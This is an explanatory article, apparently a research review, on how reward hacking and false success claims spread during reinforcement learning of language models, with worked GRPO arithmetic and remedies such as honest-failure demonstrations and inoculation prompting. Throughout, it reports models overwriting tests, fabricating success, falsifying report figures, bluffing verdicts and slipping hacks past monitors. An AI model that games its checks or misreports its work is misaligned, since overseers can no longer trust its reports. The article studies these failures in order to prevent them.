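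Repeated measurements would have given better warning. Højmark and colleagues applied the same method to preferences about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, at four checkpoints and on 14 coding tests. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted. The increase was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but mixed on more realistic agentic coding tasks. A developer who monitored only the agentic tasks might have missed the trend. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment.

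The evidence comes from a single training run, and the published honesty results cover only two of its checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the increase was not explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer. They also suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient to the model, which would explain why promise-breaking at the early checkpoint fell with either set.

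A second test was closer to a fabricated success claim than the first, which involved a broken promise. The model faced negative consequences unless it falsified the figures in a regulatory report. Beliefs about the grader again had a small effect at the early checkpoint and a large effect at the late one.

Results from the same measurement weakly suggest that taking it before training could help rank models by risk. Højmark and colleagues compared GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 with versions that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On one style preference, the gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original GPT-OSS and 2 points for the original Kimi. After the training, the gaps were 86 and 15 points. GPT-OSS had the larger gap both before and after training, and it also learned to hack more strongly, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

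### Starting rates and timing in real runs

The most direct test of whether a behaviour's starting rate predicts how soon it becomes common comes from Prime Intellect, an AI company that trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest. The reward favoured a word that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers used a different word in each run and recorded how many training steps the word took to appear in half of the stories.

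| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer, as the argument implies, though even "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent by step 100. The delay was shorter than the simple formulas imply. "Midnight" was initially one-fifth as common as "forgotten" and took 1.6 times as long, compared with about 4.3 times as long under the plain-gradient formula.

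The rarest words are also a less reliable test than they appear in the table. All six starting rates match whole-number counts out of 640, so those for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" probably come from one, two and three stories. For one occurrence in 640, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.87 percent, so "Tuesday" may not have been the rarest word. It may have been slow because it doesn't fit into a forest story. Of the other words Prime Intellect tracked, nine changed in frequency by more than five percentage points during training on "Tuesday", while "copper" fitted in easily and had almost no such effect.

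In another experiment, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden word "silver" the same but changed how it scored the visible task. When the model had to meet every requirement to earn credit, which it almost never did, the word's rate reached 50 percent after 38 steps. When the model could earn partial credit for each of seven requirements, reaching that rate took 77 steps. A developer can therefore infer little about timing from a starting rate without also knowing how much reward the model can earn honestly.

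The order of the training prompts also affects how quickly hacking spreads. For the loophole that lets a model overwrite its tests, Deng and colleagues compared four carefully designed orderings with four simpler ones, using the same starting model and problems. With the designed orderings, hacking took nearly twice as long on average to reach half of the rollouts. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives did. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when genuine solutions are rare and compete less with hacks.

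### Why repeated runs end differently

Even with every setting fixed, the outcome can depend on chance. The Qwen 3 4B study, in which hacking rose from about one response in a thousand to 79 percent, also tested monitors that tried to catch the hacks. The researchers repeated each version with three random seeds, which determine things like which tokens are sampled. Most runs either hardly hacked at all or ended up hacking in 40 to 60 percent of responses. When a language model judged which rollouts to remove from training, two of the three runs learned to hack. With a monitor that was 90 percent accurate and penalised hacks instead of removing them, the average rate was 15 percent, but nearly all of that came from one run, so an accurate forecast of the average would not have predicted the rate in any of the three runs.

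That run shows how chance can decide the outcome. A hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5, the same as an ordinary wrong answer, while one that it missed earned 3.5. If the monitor misses one hack in ten, it has an 81 percent chance of catching both hacks in a batch that contains two, in which case training does not favor them over wrong answers. With 20 hacks, it has an 88 percent chance of missing at least one. Around step 50, a few hacks got past the monitor and pushed the average reward for hacking above that of the other rollouts. By about step 100, hacks made up a fifth of the batch and earned 0.8 on average, so they reliably beat wrong answers. In another run with the same starting rate, the monitor might have caught the hacks around step 50.

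Chance could affect false reports in a similar way. If a grader checks most refund claims against the database but occasionally accepts one without checking, whether the agent develops a habit of making false claims may depend on whether one of its first false claims happens to go unchecked.

Readers who tried to repeat the Qwen 3 4B result got different outcomes. One ran the published code without a monitor and saw almost no hacking. Another got the model to hack, but sped up the experiment by training partly on rollouts from a checkpoint that already hacked. The failed attempt may have had a faulty configuration, and nobody has published an explanation, so the failure is only weak evidence that results vary naturally between runs.

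Because of this variation, Deng and colleagues forecast a range of possible onset times for each set of training choices. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probability that the model will answer each problem correctly, hack it or do neither. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes, calculates which ones GRPO would reinforce and adjusts the probabilities on every problem. It learns the size of those adjustments from a few real runs, including how much a hack on one problem raises the probability of hacks on others.

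They fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen 3 0.6B, then used it to predict the median onset of hacking in the 4B model under eight sets of training choices. Its average error was 11.3 percent. For comparison, they took ten real runs with each set and used the median of five to predict the median of the other five, which gave an average error of 23.5 percent. The two halves differed only in their random seeds, so this second error is mostly due to chance. On one of the eight sets, both methods had zero error, presumably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts and every run received the same default value. Without that set, the average errors are about 13 and 27 percent.

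This is the best evidence that measurements taken before a run can help predict when hacking will start. But the simulator used far more precise starting rates than most developers would have. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. That is about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as a 200-step training run generates. They also knew exactly which hack to look for, already had runs in which that hack had taken over, and were predicting runs that used the same problems.

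A developer could try the same approach on false success claims by labelling each rollout as a true success, a false claim or an honest failure report. The developer would need several small runs in which the habit had emerged and a reliable way to check every report. Such a simulator might predict when a type of false claim seen in those runs would become dominant, but it would have no basis for predicting a type that hadn't appeared in them.

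## Why honest failure reports must be sampled too

Reinforcement learning can strengthen honesty only if the model is sometimes honest. Suppose the refund agent claims success after every failure, and its developer replaces the careless grader with a perfect one, which checks the database and scores an honest failure report 1 and a false claim 0. On a refund that can't succeed, all 16 rollouts in a group contain false claims. Every reward is 0, so GRPO makes no update and the agent keeps making false claims.

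If the agent admits failure 1 percent of the time, 85 percent of groups of 16 rollouts contain no honest report (0.99^16). Most of the other groups contain exactly one, which gets an advantage of 3.9, so honesty can still spread quickly. In the two-message model, honest reports grow from 1 percent to half of all rollouts in about 33 units of time. Starting from one in a thousand, they take about 270 units, as long as false claims take from that rate when the grader prefers false claims.

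### What a penalty leaves behind

A harsher penalty doesn't solve this problem. If all 16 rollouts contain false claims, scoring each one −10 instead of 0 changes nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Without a baseline, penalising false claims would make them less likely, but would mostly favour whatever the agent already writes second most often. Suppose the agent makes the false claim in 97 percent of rollouts, thanks the customer without mentioning the refund in 2.9 percent, and admits the failure in 0.1 percent. Under softmax, each penalised false claim raises the evasive message's logit 29 times as much as the honest report's. GRPO also favours the evasive message when a group contains 15 false claims and one evasive message. If the false claims score −1 and the evasive message scores 0, the evasive message gets an advantage of 3.9.

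Penalising false claims suppresses them more reliably than discarding them, but neither method produces honest reports. Training can reinforce an honest report only if the agent samples one and the grader scores it above an evasive message. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may instead rate a report that discloses partial coverage below one that claims completeness. Training with such a grader would make honest reports rarer each time the agent sampled one. A developer who corrected the grader late in training might then find few honest reports left to reward.

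### When honest answers become too rare to recover

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how honest answers disappear during training. They trained small models to judge whether a program is correct. A model can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input on which it fails, but tests can't prove that a program is correct. The answer "correct" therefore earns a fixed reward without being checked, while "buggy" earns a reward only if the input makes the program fail. This lets the model bluff by calling a buggy program correct. They set up the same choice in logic puzzles, where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules.

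If the average reward for an honest attempt is lower than the reward for a bluff, every group that contains both reinforces bluffing. A group that contains only honest attempts or only bluffs has no effect on the choice between them, so the average training effect on that choice weakens as honest attempts become rare.

With the ratio at 0.80 on the easier puzzles, every run collapsed, leaving at most 3 percent of verdicts honest. At 0.95, all four runs fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. The recovery came after the remaining honest attempts had become accurate enough to earn more reward than bluffs. In four control runs, honest attempts earned a random reward with the same initial average, so accuracy brought no benefit, and all four runs collapsed.

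The recovery therefore depended on the model continuing to make honest attempts long enough to improve at them. This may not apply to failure reports, which take little skill to write. The models also judged programs and puzzles they were given rather than their own work. But in both cases, an answer stops affecting training once it no longer appears in the groups.

*Mem-π* (2026) compares starting rates more directly. It trains a model to give an agent guidance from past experience, or to abstain when it has nothing useful to offer. When the model abstained about half the time at first, its abstention rate settled within about 100 steps, but when it almost never abstained at first, the rate rose slowly to about 21 percent and never reached the level of the other version. The result shows that a model can underuse a useful option because it rarely tried it at first, although declining to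 give advice isn't the same as admitting failure.

### Showing the model how to admit failure

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on demonstrations of honest failure reports before reinforcement learning. If this raised the refund agent's honest rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, the share of groups of 16 with at least one honest report would rise from 1.6 to 56 percent. With the perfect grader, the honest rate would then reach 50 percent in about 10 units of time instead of 270.

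Several projects use a similar sequence to train models to decline questions they can't answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen 2.5 3B on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions before GRPO, to avoid biasing the model towards either response. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) first teaches a model to judge whether a question contains enough information before solving it, then uses GRPO to reward correct abstention. In the same paper, simpler training on questions with missing premises made the model's reasoning much shorter, apparently because the model had partly associated short reasoning with successful abstention. An agent that earned reward for admitting failure might similarly learn to give up early.

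*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a comparison that could show how much demonstrations help by making "I don't know" more common, and how much by teaching the model when to say it. One model goes straight to reinforcement learning. Another first learns from medical questions on which a random 30 percent of the answers have been replaced by "I don't know". A third sees that phrase only on questions the base model got wrong. If the random replacements, which don't teach the model when to use the phrase, worked as well as the targeted ones, most of the benefit of demonstrations would come from getting the phrase into the rollouts. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on reports of completed work.

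### Rewarding honest admissions

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training a model to admit failure on agent tasks. OpenAI made three kinds of task partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it couldn't finish them. Some coding tasks were too large, or required a network connection or hardware that the agent didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return errors. In the third kind, it removed something essential from the request, such as an image.

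OpenAI then measured how often responses misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. On coding tasks, the rate was 17 percent for GPT-5's reasoning model and 47 percent for o3. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11 percent and 61 percent. On the coding test, which comes closest to measuring false success claims, GPT-5 did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle and was more likely to acknowledge that it hadn't solved the task.

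The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a separate collection of unanswerable and poorly specified questions. GPT-5 correctly declined 53 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for o3. This may mean honesty improved most in situations that resembled the training tasks.

OpenAI did not publish a version of GPT-5 trained without these tasks, or the rate of honest admissions before the training began. However, o3's results suggest honest admissions may not have been rare. Even on questions with missing images, where o3 did worst, 13 percent of its responses were not deceptive. If the model that became GPT-5 started at a similar rate on every prompt, 89 percent of groups of 16 would have contained at least one such response. OpenAI may only have needed to reward honest reports the model already produced. The results therefore don't show that the method would work on a model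 that almost never admits failure.

OpenAI repeated the deception tests for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and added tests for two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Neither is a false success claim, but testing only for the original behaviours would have missed both.

The choice of impossible tasks also matters. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested whether agents assert values that their tools never returned. Agents did this in at most 1.2 percent of cases when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 46.5 percent when the tool reported success and access restrictions had hidden the value. Tasks with explicit errors would provide little training for such agents, because at a rate of 1.2 percent, 82 percent of groups of 16 reports would be entirely honest and produce no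 update. Most groups from tasks with hidden failures would contain both honest and fabricated reports. Models vary, though, and o3 was often deceptive even when its browsing tools were broken.

Impossible tasks also need to be mixed with possible ones. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a coding model only on buggy programs, it quickly learned to report bugs. But after 30 steps it called none of the correct programs correct, down from 80 percent before training. Excessive rewards for honest verdicts had a similar effect even when the training included correct programs. With the ratio at 3, two models called 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct, down from 80 and 74 percent. The refund agent could make the same mistake and report failure after a refund had gone through.

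An agent may also stop trying if the reward for admitting failure is too high. Suppose a completed refund earns a reward of 1, an admission earns 0.5 and a false claim earns nothing. An agent that completes 40 percent of refunds and falsely claims success on the rest averages 0.4, so it would do better by admitting failure every time without trying, which earns 0.5. Trying first and admitting its failures would average 0.7, but the agent has to sample that combination before training can reinforce it. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Arora and colleagues in which training produced a useful policy when the reward for a safe fallback was below the model's success rate. On this reasoning, an honest failure report should earn more than a false claim but less than the agent's chance of success, at least until the agent has learned to try first and then admit its failures.

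### Starting with a more capable model

A developer can also reduce the reward a model can gain from false claims by starting with a model that fails less often. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Kevin* after running into reward hacking while training models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The reward depended on whether a kernel gave the right results and how fast it ran compared with a reference version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

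The researchers' early experiments used models such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which often copied or called the reference version instead of writing a kernel. They think these hacks were probably the only outputs to earn any reward when the model couldn't write a correct kernel. GRPO's normalisation would then have reinforced the hacks especially strongly. A lone hack in a group of 16 would have an advantage of 3.9, compared with about 1.5 if the group also contained four genuine successes with the same reward.

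The researchers switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, but some hacks remained. When asked to combine several operations into one kernel, the model rewrote the simple ones and left the computationally intensive ones in PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

The reward formula helps explain why a stronger model wasn't enough. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch. A copy of the PyTorch version would run at the same speed and score about 1.3 if the grader accepted it, while a genuine kernel at half PyTorch's speed would score 0.8. On the evaluation tasks, only 3 percent of QwQ-32B's attempts produced a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch, even with eight rounds of revision. Most of its genuine successes would therefore have scored lower than a copy.

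QwQ-32B produced a correct kernel in 11 percent of attempts on average, but it failed all 16 attempts on 44 percent of the tasks. On tasks like those, a hack could still have been the only output that earned a reward.

After training with the checks in place, the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56 to 82 percent. Baronio and colleagues did not report hacking rates for each model or test the stronger model and the stricter checks separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed. A stronger refund agent would similarly face fewer tasks on which only a false claim could earn reward. But it would still need to sample honest reports on the tasks it failed.

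### Permitting the behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, by contrast, the developer trains the model on prompts with an added instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before the model is used. The behaviour becomes more common in the rollouts, but the model may learn to connect it with the instruction.

When Khalifa and colleagues used such an instruction with Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, both models hacked almost every time during training. Once the researchers removed the instruction, hacking almost disappeared.

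A small extension of the two-message model suggests how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of a false claim are the sum of a general tendency and a response to the training prompt, and training changes both equally. Before training, the agent makes false claims 0.1 percent of the time without a special prompt. The table shows what happens if training raises the rate to 99 percent under each type of prompt.

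| Prompt during training | False claims before training, with the prompt | False claims after training, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No special prompt | 0.1% | 99% |
| Fixed but irrelevant prompt | 0.1% | 24% |
| Weak permission | 1% | 9% |
| Strong permission | 90% | 0.3% |

A strong instruction works best because it makes the agent give the false claim so often that training has little left to change. An irrelevant prompt also helps, because half of what the agent learns depends on the prompt, which is later removed. This fits an observation by Riché and Warncke, cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), that part of the benefit comes from having any fixed prompt during training. The table is only an illustration, since a real model may not divide the learning equally.

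Results in reinforcement learning have been mixed. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it gives only partial protection against reward hacking. In the Qwen 3 4B study, some runs rarely hacked after the researchers removed the prompt, while others had almost fully learned to hack. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

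Developers can also use inoculation prompting to try to stop reward hacking from leading to other misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* compared it with training on synthetic documents that presented hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. Such documents could be useful if they prepared a model for later training that the developer didn't control. In interviews and debates, the document-trained model expressed more approval of hacking, including its own.

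The researchers then trained the models to hack and measured misbehaviour such as blackmail, framing a colleague and deceiving users. Models trained to hack with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Those trained to hack without the prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale, or between 0.37 and 0.55 if they had also been trained on the documents. The models trained on the documents were worse on all ten parts of the scale. The documents made the wider effects of hacking worse, even though they seemed to have changed the model's opinion of it.

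One possible explanation is that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour. A separate set of documents did create a new one between hacking and a style of ethical reasoning, which appeared after the model learned to hack. But the study used only Llama 3.3 70B and one training environment. It also cites Golechha and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their models.

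None of these experiments measured false success claims. Even if inoculation prompting stopped such claims from spreading, it would not teach the agent to admit failure. An instruction that permits false claims would probably make honest reports rarer in the rollouts, and a grader that scored false claims higher would give the honest reports no reward anyway.

### Whether a delay is enough

If the grader still scores false success claims above honest failure reports, making false claims rarer at the start of training may only delay the model learning to make them. Whether the delay matters depends on how long training lasts.

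Suppose a run uses 5,000 groups of 16 rollouts on refunds that can't succeed, with a learning rate of 1. In the two-message model, a false claim that starts at one in 10,000 reaches half of all rollouts after about 2,600 groups and dominates by the end. A claim that starts at one in 100,000 would need about 26,000 groups to reach half. When the run stops, its average rate has risen only to about one in 81,000, and there is a 45 percent chance that the agent has never made the claim.

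*Shallow Beliefs* gives a real example of this difference. Its training lasted only 24 steps. Nearly every run with the document-trained model was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The original model learned more slowly and less reliably, and some of its runs never learned to hack, though some of those might have with more steps.

The protection lasts only as long as the delay. If the developer starts a second run from the final policy of the first, the rate of false claims starts where the first run left it. Training on other tasks could also raise that rate, so the developer would need to measure it again before each run.

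The same arithmetic applies to honest reports when the grader rewards them. In the code experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov, both models bluffed for a long period even at a ratio of 1.25, which favoured honest verdicts. Their honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A longer run might have made these models honest, but with a grader that favours false claims, it would give those claims more time to take over.
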